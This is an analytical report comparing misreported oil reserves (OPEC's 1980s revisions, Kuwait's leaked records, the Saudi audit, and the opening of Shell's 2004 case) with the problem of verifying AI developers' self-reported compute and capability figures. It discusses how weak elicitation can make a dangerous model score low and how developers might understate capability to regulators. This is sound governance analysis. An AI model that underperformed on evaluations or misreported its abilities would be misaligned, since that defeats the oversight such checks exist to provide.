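# Misreported oil reserves and what they imply for verifying AI compute and capability claims

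## What is reported, who reports it and why the figures can mislead

Oil reserves are the quantities of oil that companies and governments expect to recover profitably from known fields. Investors use them to value oil companies, and members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have used them to bargain over how much each may produce. The oil's owners supply nearly all of these figures, and some have misreported them. Shell cut its reported figure for the strictest class of reserves by a fifth in 2004, and several OPEC members announced enormous increases in the 1980s with few discoveries to explain them.

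AI developers also report on themselves, telling regulators, customers and investors how much computing went into a model and what the model can do. Outsiders can check only part of this. The oil industry has decades of experience with what goes wrong when companies report on themselves, so its record may help anyone who has to verify claims about AI. Nobody appears to have made the comparison at length in print. It needs to be tested case by case, and it fails in places.

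### How an oil reserve becomes a number

Geologists have to estimate how much oil a field holds because they can't measure it directly. Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) explain why in *Definition and interpretation of reserve estimates*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre. A reservoir may have a very complicated shape, and the oil sits in tiny pores in the rock, with the share of oil varying from place to place. Only a borehole confirms that oil is there at all, so geologists have to infer what lies between wells.

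Engineers first estimate the oil in place, meaning all the oil in the reservoir, and then the recovery factor, the share that existing technology can bring to the surface. Multiplying the two gives the recoverable oil, so a field with 30 billion barrels in place and a recovery factor of one third holds 10 billion recoverable barrels. Small changes in the recovery factor make a large difference. Thompson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that better technology could raise the world average from 35 to 50 per cent, which would add about 1.2 trillion barrels to world reserves without any new fields. For comparison, OPEC's latest figure for the world's proved reserves, for the end of 2025, is 1.573 trillion barrels, according to BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026), a Latvian news report.

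Reserves also depend on whether the oil would be profitable to extract. The industry's main standard, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), defines reserves as oil that has been discovered, can be recovered, is commercial to extract and is still in the ground. Discovered oil that fails the commercial test is classed as "contingent resources", and a price change can move oil between the two classes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, normally makes companies use the average price over the past twelve months, so a year of low prices can shrink a company's reserves without any change in the oil underground.

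Last, somebody decides how much to declare. Thompson and colleagues call this the more political step.

### Proved, probable and possible

Oil reserves are classed as proved, probable or possible, by degree of confidence. Proved reserves, the strictest class, are oil that the owner can recover with reasonable certainty under present prices, technology and rules. *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the SEC's definitions. Where engineers work with probabilities, there should be at least a 90 per cent chance that the field yields the proved figure or more. The chance should be at least 50 per cent for the total of proved and probable reserves, and at least 10 per cent for the total of all three classes.

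Thompson and colleagues give an example that shows how much these classes can differ. Suppose engineers see a 90 per cent chance of recovering at least 1 billion barrels from a property, a 50 per cent chance of at least 10 billion and a 10 per cent chance of at least 20 billion. Proved reserves are then 1 billion barrels, probable reserves the next 9 billion and possible reserves the 10 billion after that. A company that reported 10 billion barrels as "proved" would overstate its proved reserves tenfold without changing any measurements.

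Adding properties together also distorts the figures. If a company owns two such properties, simple addition gives 2 billion proved barrels. But if the two are independent, the chance of getting at least 2 billion barrels in total is usually above 90 per cent, because a good result on one can make up for a poor result on the other. Similarly, one die shows more than 1 in five throws out of six (83 per cent), while two dice total more than 2 in 35 throws out of 36 (97 per cent). The SEC requires simple addition, so a large company's proved total should be more conservative than the 90 per cent label implies.

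How cautious "proved" estimates are in practice depends on the estimators. By convention, such an estimate should have a 90 per cent chance of being met or exceeded. Thompson and colleagues report two studies that compared proved estimates with later results. The estimates held up about 60 per cent of the time in Canadian data and 65 per cent in US data. This evidence is thin, and nobody can repeat the comparison for countries that keep their field records private. But it shows that stated probabilities can be tested against results from many fields, even though one disappointing field is not enough to refute a 90 per cent estimate.

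### The two AI figures: compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train an AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold at the same figure. It presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and places further duties on its developer.

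Compute resembles oil already produced more than oil still in the ground. The operations have already run on physical chips that drew electricity, and in principle someone can count them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats a common argument that compute suits regulation because it is detectable and quantifiable in ways that a model's capabilities are not. But deciding which operations belong to which model is a question of classification that leaves room for judgement, much like deciding which barrels are proved. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind a model, and that a developer could claim to have spread it over several models or wasted much of it.

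Capability is harder to measure than compute. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a dangerous pathogen, somebody has to run a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. A model might solve 20 out of 100 tasks at the first attempt and 50 when testers give it software tools and several tries, and both scores would be accurate. Elicitation is roughly like the recovery factor in oil, because the amount of oil recovered also depends on how hard and how well people try.

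The comparison between oil reserves and AI capabilities has limits. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability can still score low if the testers make too little effort to elicit it. Once an oil field runs dry, the number of barrels sold settles how large its reserves were. There is no such final total for a model, because a better technique may elicit more from it next year. Evaluators also have no convention for stating their confidence that is as settled as the 90, 50 and 10 per cent levels used for oil reserves.

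*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. This is partly why they regulate by compute, as a stand-in for capability.

### Who reports, and to whom

Oil companies with shares on US exchanges report their reserves to the SEC and, through it, to investors. The eCFR's *Disclosure of reserves* requires them to publish proved reserves and lets them add probable and possible ones. They may leave out a country whose government forbids disclosure. They do not have to hire an outside auditor, but a company that says its reserves were audited must file the auditor's report.

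Most of the world's oil lies outside this system. State-owned companies hold about 90 per cent of reserves and reveal little about their methods, according to Visualizing Energy's *Why do oil reserve estimates vary so widely?*, from a university-based research group. OPEC publishes its members' figures in its annual bulletin. Their reported reserves made up 79 per cent of the world total for 2024, according to S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025). Thompson and colleagues noted in 2009 that OPEC admitted no outside auditors.

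Published reserve tables often share a source, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation. The Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas reserves* takes its numbers for OPEC members from OPEC's own bulletin. Owen, Inderwildi and King (2010), in *The status of conventional world oil reserves*, found that international agencies mostly republished what such surveys had gathered. Company and country figures also may not measure the same thing. According to a note to the country data at Our World in Data (2026), the series does not necessarily meet the definitions that companies use for the SEC.

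AI developers report compute to regulators and, voluntarily, to the public. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check it. The American federal reporting rule lapsed when the government revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Claims about capability appear mainly in developers' own publications, though the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their makers. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to send confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from AI that they use internally, and California also requires them to publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

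### When misreporting pays

A small piece of arithmetic shows when a reporter has reason to bend a figure. Let g be the gain from a false figure, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the loss to the reporter if that happens. Misreporting pays when

g > p × L

Suppose a reporter gains g = 10 by misreporting and loses L = 100 if detected, in the same unit. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and the reporter still gains by misreporting. If it is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20 and honest reporting is the better choice. Misreporting is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 200 would lower that threshold to 5 per cent, so heavy fines can make up for a shortage of inspectors.

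The loss deters misreporting only to the extent that it falls on the person who chooses the figure. A manager may collect a bonus this year and leave before the misreporting is discovered. If there is a one-in-four chance that the manager can still be penalised by then, L falls from 100 to 25 and p has to exceed 40 per cent. If the chance is one in ten, L is 10, and even certain detection only cancels the gain. The company and its shareholders may still lose the full 100, but that does not deter a manager who will have left. A rule that lets the company reclaim old bonuses puts part of the loss back on the manager.

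Sovereign states are harder to deter, because no regulator can fine them and their own courts are unlikely to try. A state caught misreporting might suffer embarrassment and lose some trust among lenders, say a loss of 5 in all. If it gains 10 by misreporting, it still comes out ahead even if detection is certain (p = 100 per cent), so better inspection alone would not deter it. Other states would have to reduce the gain, either by tying nothing valuable to the reported figure or by taking back whatever the state obtained by misreporting.

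*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that AI developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published statements against them. In the inequality, this written record raises L. The point is fair, but it depends on somebody finding out that a statement was false, and p may be small where outsiders see little of the evidence.

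The inequality also ignores that many people would not lie at any odds, and that those who would may misjudge the odds. Noticing that a figure turned out wrong is also different from detecting a lie. The definition of proved reserves allows one honest estimate in ten to fall short, so a regulator who punished every shortfall would punish honest engineers too, and would teach all engineers to report too little.

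### Too high and too low

The gain can lie on either side of the truth.

| Figure | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| A company's oil reserves | Share price, bonuses, cheaper loans | Taxes, fear of lawsuits if the oil does not appear |
| A state's oil reserves | A larger quota, foreign investment, prestige | Secrecy, a stronger hand in bargaining |
| Training compute | Investment, prestige | Legal duties above a threshold, secrecy towards competitors |
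| A model's capability | Customers, investment, prestige | Regulation of dangerous models, lawsuits, delays to release |

Incentives can also shift between overstating and understating over time, which makes an old figure a poor baseline for judging a new one. Thompson and colleagues don't treat the increases in reserves that OPEC countries reported in the 1980s as proven overstatements, partly because the same countries may have had reasons to understate their reserves before.

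An oil company publishes one proved total for its investors, lenders and regulators, so its incentives to overstate and understate reserves partly offset each other. An AI model has many capabilities and many scores, so its developer can overstate to one audience and understate to another. For example, the developer can tell customers that the model does the work of an expert programmer and tell a regulator that it falls short of an expert attacker, though the two skills overlap. An examiner who looks for only one of these biases will miss the other.

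### Lies, recklessness, loose definitions and honest error

Owen and colleagues trace the confusion in public oil data to the lack of binding standards, disagreement over when a resource becomes a commercial reserve, deliberate misreporting and technical uncertainty. The property with a proved 1 billion barrels shows how misreporting differs from honest error. An owner who knows that the evidence supports 1 billion but publishes 10 billion is lying. An owner who publishes 10 billion without looking at the evidence, or after dismissing the engineers' warnings, is being reckless. Both are misreporting. If the owner publishes 1 billion on good evidence and the wells yield 600 million, that is an honest error, and the rules should allow for it.

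Loose definitions are harder to classify, because two people can follow different rules in good faith and reach very different figures. Owen and colleagues give the example of Canada's tar sands, which one trade journal counted as 4.9 billion barrels of reserves and another as 172.7 billion. But a loose definition is also convenient for someone with a stake in the figure. Visualizing Energy notes that OPEC counts the heavy oil of Venezuela, a member, but leaves out the oil sands of Canada, a non-member, without explaining why.

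All of these can look alike from outside, because in each case a number is reported and later revised. Honest errors should go in both directions, as they did in the North Sea, where Thompson and colleagues describe revisions of up to 70 per cent upwards and downwards. Errors that repeatedly favour the reporter are grounds for suspicion, though sincere optimism would produce the same pattern. To tell optimism from deception, an investigator has to learn what the reporter knew at the time, which requires access to the engineers' files and internal messages. The equivalent evidence for an AI model with a suspiciously low score on a dangerous task is a full record of what the testers tried, how long they tried it and what they left out.

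## The OPEC reserve revisions of the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1988, five OPEC members around the Persian Gulf raised their reported oil reserves by 237 billion barrels, or almost 60 per cent. They had found no large new fields and did not explain how they arrived at the new figures. Outsiders have argued ever since about how much of that oil exists. The case matters for AI because governments that make claims about their own AI systems may also have rivals who report on themselves, with nobody able to check the claims.

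### Six countries in a few years

Ali Hussain, who had worked in OPEC's own economics department, listed the increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005). Kuwait went first and added 26 billion barrels in 1984. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) added 64 billion and Iran 34 billion in 1986, Iraq added 28 billion in 1987, and Saudi Arabia added 85 billion in 1988. Oil & Gas Journal's *SIX OPEC NATIONS HAVE 70.5% OF WORLD'S PROVEN OIL RESERVES* gives the totals these countries had reached by the end of the round. Subtracting Hussain's increases from those totals gives rough starting figures, in billions of barrels:

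| Country | Year of the jump | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 69 | 95 | 38% |
| UAE | 1986 | 34 | 98 | 188% |
| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 | 58% |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 | 39% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 | 50% |
| All five | | 404 | 641 | 59% |

The article prints Iran's total as 39, evidently a misprint for 93, the only value that makes the countries' figures add up to the printed sum. The starting figures are slightly too high where a country made small additions after its big jump. A blog post, *OPEC countries* (2009), reports that Kuwait's reserves rose from 67 to 92 billion barrels and the UAE's from 33 to 97 billion, which roughly match the article's figures.

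The reported reserves of Venezuela, the sixth country, rose more gradually. Its state oil company reported 58.5 billion barrels at the end of 1988, according to *Venezuelan Crude Oil Reserves Raised to 58.5bn Barrels* (1989), an article in the oil industry newsletter MEES. That was more than three times the figure from ten years earlier, which must have been below 20 billion. Venezuela added only 0.4 billion in 1988.

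Sources differ on the dates and sizes of these jumps. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, puts Kuwait's jump in 1985, Iraq's in 1988 and Saudi Arabia's in 1990. A one-year gap could arise if one compiler counts reserves on 31 December and another on 1 January, but that doesn't explain the two-year gap for Saudi Arabia. Iraq's increase is 28 billion barrels in Hussain's list but 53 billion in the US data, where reserves rise from 47 to 100 billion. The dates and increases below are Hussain's unless another source is named.

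The timing is also odd because a fall in the oil price should, if anything, shrink proved reserves. Rafael Sandrea, a petroleum engineer, recalls in Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003) that oil fell below 10 dollars a barrel in the summer of 1986, the year the UAE and Iran announced their increases. Gulf oil is cheap to produce, so the low price may not have reduced reserves much, but it can't explain why the totals went up.

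### Reserves that never ran down

After the jumps, the figures stopped moving. Reserves should follow a simple sum from one year to the next:

reserves at the end of the year = reserves at the start + additions − production

If the total stays the same, additions must have equalled production. Hussain compared the frozen totals with what each country pumped in the meantime, again in billions of barrels:

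| Country | Reported reserves | Years without change | Oil pumped in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 96.5 | 1991–2002 | 7.8 |
| UAE | 98.1 | 1987–1995 | 6.7 |
| Iran | 92.9 | 1986–1993 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 100.0 | 1987–1995 | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | about 261 | 1991–1997 | 20.9 |

Kuwait's figure could have stayed correct for twelve years only if its engineers had proved as much new oil each year as the country produced, to the nearest 100 million barrels. Hussain doubted that this had happened, and it seems far more likely that nobody updated the number.

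The Saudi figure is less suspicious than the Kuwaiti one, because it moved a little and the country has a huge stock of known oil. Saudi Arabia reported about 261 billion barrels every year for almost three decades, as El Gamal, Cornwell and Lawler (2019) noted for Reuters. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, later explained to bond investors in its *Global Medium Term Note Programme* (2019) that it replaces the oil it pumps by exploring and by revising its estimates for existing fields. From 2016 to 2018 it replaced 104 per cent on average. A company in that position could book just enough new reserves each year to keep the total level. The published number would then reflect policy as much as measurement, but it would not necessarily be false.

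The freeze shows that these countries did not remeasure their reserves each year. It is much weaker evidence about whether the totals were too high to begin with. Kuwait's missing 7.8 billion barrels are only 8 per cent of 96.5 billion, whereas the dispute over the jumps concerns a quarter of Kuwait's total and nearly two thirds of the UAE's.

Reference works also repeated the frozen figures, including the series behind Our World in Data's *Oil proved reserves* (2025), which draws partly on OPEC and two trade journals. One of those journals sometimes departed from the official figures. World Oil (2002) listed only 61.9 billion barrels for Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds nearly all of the UAE's oil, while the official UAE total was about 98 billion. But it repeated Kuwait's 96.5 billion unchanged.

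### Did quotas depend on reserves?

The usual explanation for the jumps is that OPEC members wanted larger quotas. OPEC first allotted each member a share of total output in March 1982, when demand had slumped and the price was falling. A country with a larger quota could sell more oil without breaking the agreement.

Accounts differ on how closely OPEC tied quotas to reserves. Owen and colleagues follow the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, in saying that members agreed to set quotas in proportion to reserves. Hussain wrote only that reserves partly determined quotas.

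Sandrea's history of the quotas does not fit the stronger version. The original quotas of 1982 followed each country's capacity to produce, and OPEC suspended them in 1986 after several revisions. In that year it studied how to build a lasting formula and considered eight criteria:

- reserves
- production capacity
- historical share of production
- domestic oil consumption
- production costs
- dependence on oil exports
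- population
- external debt

OPEC members objected to every proposed criterion for setting quotas. Many regarded their reserves as a state secret, and they feared that if quotas depended on reserves, a new discovery could suddenly upset the distribution. Using capacity would favour countries rich enough to build wells they did not need. Using past production would encourage everyone to pump more whenever demand was high. Using population might give a country a larger quota than it could produce, and giving indebted countries larger quotas would reward bad financial management. Members never agreed on a formula. In the next big revision of quotas, in September 1993, OPEC settled on a compromise that followed historical production and brought quotas closer to current capacity. Those quotas were still in force a decade later.

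OPEC apparently never had a rule in the 1980s that converted reserves into quotas. Kuwait revised its figure two years before the study of the eight criteria, so it wasn't responding to that either. But members had been bargaining over shares since 1982, and each could expect larger reserves to strengthen its claim. Sandrea thinks they raised their figures to position themselves for a quota system they saw coming. A fixed formula would have given them a stronger motive, but this explanation fits the dates better.

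Some economists have tried to infer the rule from the quotas OPEC set. According to MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), John Gault and three co-authors found an "implicit logic" in them, even though the search for a "scientific" formula had failed because members disagreed about how much weight to give population, capacity, reserves and past output. But it is hard to say how much reserves counted. Yahyai, in *Importance of variable's weights for OPEC Production Quotas Allocation*, ran regressions on six national characteristics for 1982 to 2002 and found that the estimated weights changed with the period and the choice of variables. A minister in 1985 could not have known how much an extra 10 billion barrels of reserves would raise the country's quota.

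Proposals for setting quotas still included reserves years later. *Fairness Measures and Importance Weights for Allocating Quotas to OPEC Member Countries* (Alsalem, Sharma and Troutt, 1997) based fair quotas on four factors: reserves, capacity, income per person and the need for domestic investment. OPEC was still sponsoring workshops on how to assign quotas in February 2003, when Gault spoke at one (*Allocation Of OPEC Quotas*, 2003).

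Even an uncertain gain was enough reason to misreport, because a state that nobody can inspect or fine risks almost nothing by doing so. The same could happen with AI. If governments signal that they may regulate based on a number developers report, developers have a reason to skew that number while the rule is still under discussion.

Later increases give some further support to the quota motive. Tippee (2010) points out in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* that quotas hardly mattered from 2002 to 2008, when the market needed nearly all the oil OPEC could produce. By 2010 members had spare capacity again, and they expected that Iraq, which still had no quota, would soon need one. That October Iraq raised its reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels. Within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion, moving back ahead of Iraq.

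Venezuela fits the quota explanation less well, because much of the rise in its reserves came in years when quotas hardly mattered. Its reserves rose from 80 billion barrels in 2004 to 211 billion in 2009, according to a summary of the *OPEC Annual Statistical Bulletin*. Venezuela had begun to count the heavy oil of its Orinoco region, and whether that oil counts as reserves depends more on definitions and price than on bargaining.

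### What a reserve-based quota would have been worth

Suppose that the five Gulf producers had really divided their output in proportion to reserves. The figures in the first table then give each country's share after every round of revisions:

| Country | Before | After Kuwait's revision (1984) | After the UAE's and Iran's (1986) | After Iraq's (1987) | After Saudi Arabia's (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
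| Kuwait | 17.1% | 22.1% | 18.0% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| UAE | 8.4% | 7.9% | 18.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| Iraq | 17.8% | 16.7% | 13.6% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 42.1% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 39.8% |

Kuwait was the first to raise its reported reserves, but it ended with a smaller share of the group's total than it had at the beginning, because its reserves rose by 38 per cent while the total rose by 59 per cent. Its share grew at first, then fell as the others responded. After Iraq's revision in 1987 it was back at 17.1 per cent, and Saudi Arabia's revision then lowered it further.

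Kuwait would still have done worse by leaving its figure alone. If the other four had made their revisions and Kuwait had stayed at 69 billion barrels, its share would have been 69 out of 615 billion, or 11.2 per cent. With 10 million barrels a day to divide, Kuwait would have received 1.71 million before anyone revised, 2.21 million while it was ahead, 1.48 million at the end, and only 1.12 million if it alone had kept its old figure. Revising also helped Saudi Arabia, which recovered most of its original share by adding 85 billion barrels and would otherwise have stayed at 30.6 per cent.

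Only the UAE clearly increased its share, because it nearly tripled its reported reserves. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so the five could not all gain by reporting more oil. But once one country had raised its figure, each of the others had a reason to do the same, whether or not it believed its new number.

Kuwait's share falls even further, from 18.2 to 14.8 per cent, with the US government's starting figure of 47 billion barrels for Iraq. Iraq then gains about three percentage points instead of losing a little share. These results are hypothetical, since no such formula ever applied.

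### Had the foreign companies reported too little?

A more innocent explanation is that Gulf governments may have been correcting reserve figures that Western companies had understated. Those companies ran the Gulf's oil fields until the governments took them over, and Saudi Arabia completed its takeover of Aramco between 1976 and 1980, according to Energy Voice.

A foreign company may have kept its figures low because the host government could use a large number to argue for higher taxes or faster production, and because the company had little need to prove oil that it would not pump for fifty years. Early estimates for giant fields also often turn out to be too small. Saudi Aramco reports that estimated reserves at its Abqaiq field have grown more than 13.5-fold since production began there in 1944.

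But Abqaiq's growth took 74 years, while Saudi Arabia added 85 billion barrels in a single year. If the kingdom was correcting an old understatement, it waited about eight years after the takeover to do so. It would also be a strange coincidence if five governments had all corrected their records within four years of each other, just when they were bargaining over quotas. None of them described the studies behind the new numbers, though doing so would have been the easiest way to answer the doubts.

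Both explanations may be partly right. The old figures may have been too low, and governments may have chosen the timing and size of the correction for political reasons. The true totals would then lie between the old and new figures, or even above the new ones, and where they fall could vary considerably by country.

### Counting every added barrel as false

In 2010, Owen and colleagues took the strictest approach and subtracted what they called false additions, made during OPEC's "fight for quotas", from published world totals. They cited two earlier estimates of these additions, 287 and 300 billion barrels. The Oil & Gas Journal had put world reserves at 1,342 billion barrels. Subtracting 172.7 billion of Canadian tar sands and 287 billion of OPEC additions left 882 billion. After similar calculations for other sources, they concluded that the world had 850 to 900 billion barrels of conventional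 oil, meaning oil that flows without special treatment.

The Oil & Gas Journal's article on the six countries put their total increase over five years at 308 billion barrels, from 391 to 699 billion. Subtracting 287 to 300 billion as false additions treats nearly all of that increase as invented. That would be right only if the old figures had been correct and nobody had learned anything since, and Owen and colleagues did not examine any field records to check.

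A second method gave a similar answer. It extrapolated past discoveries to a final world total of about 2,000 billion barrels. Producers had already extracted about 1,130 billion, which left 870 billion. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jean Laherrère, a petroleum geologist, supplied the discovery data and also co-authored the estimate of 287 billion.

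### The Kuwaiti records

In January 2006 a trade newsletter, Petroleum Intelligence Weekly, reported that it had seen internal records of the state-run Kuwait Oil Company. Kuwait's official reserves were about 99 billion barrels, but the records showed about 48 billion, of which only 24 billion were fully proven, according to *Kuwait oil reserves only half official estimate-PIW* (2006), a Reuters story reprinted by Resilience. Burgan, the country's largest field, held 15 billion of the proven barrels.

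Kuwait's published total did not distinguish between proved, probable and possible reserves. If it covered only proved reserves, as it was listed in international tables, it was about four times too high on the leaked figures. If it covered all three classes, it was still about twice the company's own total. So if the leaked records were complete and genuine, a loose definition can't explain the whole gap.

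That is uncertain because only the newsletter had seen them. The company's chairman, Farouk al-Zanki, said he had no idea where the figure came from and didn't think it was accurate, according to Dawn's *Kuwait casts doubt on accuracy of PIW reserves*. Traders took the news seriously, and the price of Brent crude, the European benchmark, rose by $2 a barrel that day.

People inside Kuwait also pressed for an answer. A local consultancy called on the government to publish the correct figures, according to Arab News. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kuwait trying to clarify oil reserves* quotes a new energy minister's promise of a number supported by scientific studies and international certificates. Opposition members of parliament then forced a session on the subject, but the government held it behind closed doors. The acting oil minister came out of it and told reporters that reserves were 100 billion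 barrels, according to Oil Change International's *Kuwait*. Some time later, OPEC's figure for the country was 101.5 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Kuwait's production will not soon show which reserve figure is right. The country pumped about 0.65 billion barrels a year between 1991 and 2002. At that pace, even 24 billion barrels would last 37 years, so Kuwait could keep producing normally for decades under either figure. Faster pumping would show the answer sooner, but only an outside check of the fields could provide it now.

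### The Saudi audit

Saudi Arabia did allow such a check. While preparing to sell shares in Aramco, it hired DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy that later worked on the OPEC+ audit of production capacity. The energy ministry announced the result in January 2019, in a statement carried by Zawya. The consultants had examined 54 of Aramco's 368 oil reservoirs and found 213.1 billion barrels of proved reserves. Aramco's own estimate for the same reservoirs was 210.9 billion, about 1 per cent lower.

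The consultants made their own reserve estimates. According to their letter, printed in the bond prospectus, they mapped the reservoirs from well measurements and rock samples, estimated the oil in place, and chose recovery factors in light of each reservoir's production history. They had no stake in the fields, their fee did not depend on the result, and they visited some of the sites. But their information came from Aramco's files and staff, and they accepted what the company told them about matters such as past production, costs and prices without independently verifying it.

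The announcement also included reserves that the audit had not covered. The ministry put reserves in Aramco's area at 263.1 billion barrels by adding the consultants' 213.1 billion to about 50 billion that only Aramco had estimated, in 314 smaller reservoirs. Bloomberg's *Independent Audit #Saudi Oil Reserves Raises Question on Value* (2019) treated the whole amount as confirmed. Aramco told bond investors that checking the smaller reservoirs would have taken several more years. It had chosen which reservoirs to submit, which was reasonable given that 54 of them held about 80 per cent of the oil, but the biggest reservoirs are also likely to be the ones that engineers know best.

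The letter printed in the prospectus narrowed the scope further by counting only the oil that Aramco can extract before its right to produce ends, in 2077 at the latest unless it is renegotiated. Goehring & Rozencwajg's *Analyzing the DeGolyer & MacNaughton Audit of Saudi Crude Oil Reserves* (2019), by an investment firm, calculates that the letter covers 162 billion barrels of crude oil. The ministry's figure of 213.1 billion covers the full life of the reservoirs. The letter therefore supports 162 billion barrels, the ministry's account of the consultants' work supports roughly another 51 billion, and only Aramco's own claim supports the last 50 billion.

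Goehring & Rozencwajg then left out the smaller reservoirs altogether, which goes too far, because an auditor's failure to examine a reservoir isn't evidence that it is empty. In *Saudi Arabia's independent audit of its oil and gas reserves dispels debate*, Mills reaches the more balanced conclusion that the audit confirmed a familiar number but left the key questions open.

Even so, the audit is the best available test of whether the old Saudi figure was too low. Before the revision, the kingdom reported about 170 billion barrels. By Hussain's figures, it pumped about 3 billion a year in the 1990s and almost 4 billion a year by 2018. At 3 billion a year, it would have pumped 90 billion between 1988 and 2017. If the old figure had been right, about 80 billion would have remained, but the consultants found 213 billion in the 54 largest reservoirs alone. Adding back the 90 billion gives more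 than 300 billion, which is above even the 255 billion that Saudi Arabia claimed after its revision.

If the audit is broadly right, the old Saudi figure was much too low, and Owen and colleagues were wrong to subtract the Saudi increase. But Saudi Arabia may still have misreported its reserves in 1988, because thirty years of drilling and better technology may have proved oil that nobody could honestly have called proved at the time. Only the Saudi engineers' files from the 1980s could settle that, and the audit covered the reservoirs as they stood at the end of 2017.

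The evidence from Kuwait, though weak, suggests the opposite. No single discount is likely to be right for all of these countries, and there is not even a leak or partial audit for Iran, Iraq or the UAE.

### The shortage that did not come

Doubts about OPEC's figures added to a wider fear that the world would soon run short of oil. Hussain thought in 2005 that world production might soon peak. Owen and colleagues expected supply to fall behind demand between 2010 and 2015 unless a recession held demand down. Colin Campbell, a geologist and Laherrère's co-author on the estimate of 287 billion false barrels, had predicted in 1998 that conventional oil output would start to fall within ten years.

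Jaffe, Medlock and Soligo noted in *The Status of World Oil Reserves* that the decline in oil supply forecast for the 2000s had not occurred, because high prices had encouraged companies to develop oil that earlier forecasts left out. In North Dakota's Bakken shale, for example, output rose from less than 100,000 barrels a day in 2005 to an estimated 375,000 in 2011. By January 2019, a Bloomberg columnist worried instead that Saudi Arabia might still have most of its oil in the ground when the world no longer wanted it.

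The absence of an early shortage does not show that OPEC's figures were right, because the new oil that Jaffe and colleagues describe came largely from American shale, which is not evidence of how much oil lies under Kuwait. Doubtful reserves did not imply an early shortage, as Tippee shows with a simple calculation. At 2010 output, Kuwait's reported reserves would have lasted 168 years, Iraq's 136 and Iran's 99. If 30 per cent of the barrels were "political", they would still have lasted 117, 95 and 69 years. Supply over the next decade or two depended on how many wells these countries chose to drill, and hardly at all on the disputed oil.

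Showing that a government had a motive to exaggerate its reserves does not reveal the true figure, and the same applies to any self-reported number. Owen and colleagues had good reason to distrust OPEC's figures, but they replaced them with an estimate that was also uncertain, and the forecasts they made from it were a false alarm.

### A measure that nobody could use

OPEC's own negotiators may have had the most reason to regret the revisions. Sandrea estimates that members reported almost five times the reserves that other producers needed to sustain the same output. Part of that difference may be genuine, since Gulf states can choose to pump slowly. But it would have made a quota formula based on reserves produce absurd results. If an exporter such as Norway had joined OPEC with reserves typical of non-OPEC producers, it would have received about a fifth of the quota of an existing member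 that produced the same amount.

Sandrea therefore wanted OPEC to base quotas on production capacity, which a country can demonstrate by pumping at full rate for a month while a committee observes. Reserves might have been one criterion if members had reported them honestly, but he concluded that so much manipulation had made them useless for any quota system.

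## Shell's overstated reserves, 1998–2004

Between January and May 2004, Royal Dutch/Shell removed 4.47 billion barrels from its proved reserves, about 23 per cent of the total it had reported for the end of 2002. Because Shell's shares traded in New York, London and Amsterdam, regulators could demand its files, including the emails and memos in which managers discussed the figures at the time. The OPEC revisions lack such evidence because nobody could demand files from Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

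Much of that evidence appears in the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004), issued when it settled with Shell. The SEC (2004) made the same allegations in a complaint to a federal court in Texas. The audit committee of Shell's board also hired a law firm, Davis Polk & Wardwell, to investigate. *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (Shell, 2004) contains the firm's summary. No court tested either account, and Davis Polk's witnesses did not speak under oath. But both accounts rely heavily on documents from the time, which are harder to explain away than later recollections.

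### What Shell took off its books

Shell counts its oil and gas together in barrels of oil equivalent, shortened here to "barrels". On 9 January 2004, it announced a first cut of 3.9 billion barrels to its reserves. Outside engineers then helped Shell check about 90 per cent of its reserves, and further cuts brought the total cut to 4.47 billion barrels by late May. After another review in the second half of the year, Shell removed 1.37 billion more.

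The oil and gas still existed, but Shell had called it proved when it belonged in a less certain class. Malcolm Brinded, the new head of exploration and production, expected to book about 85 per cent of it as proved again within ten years.

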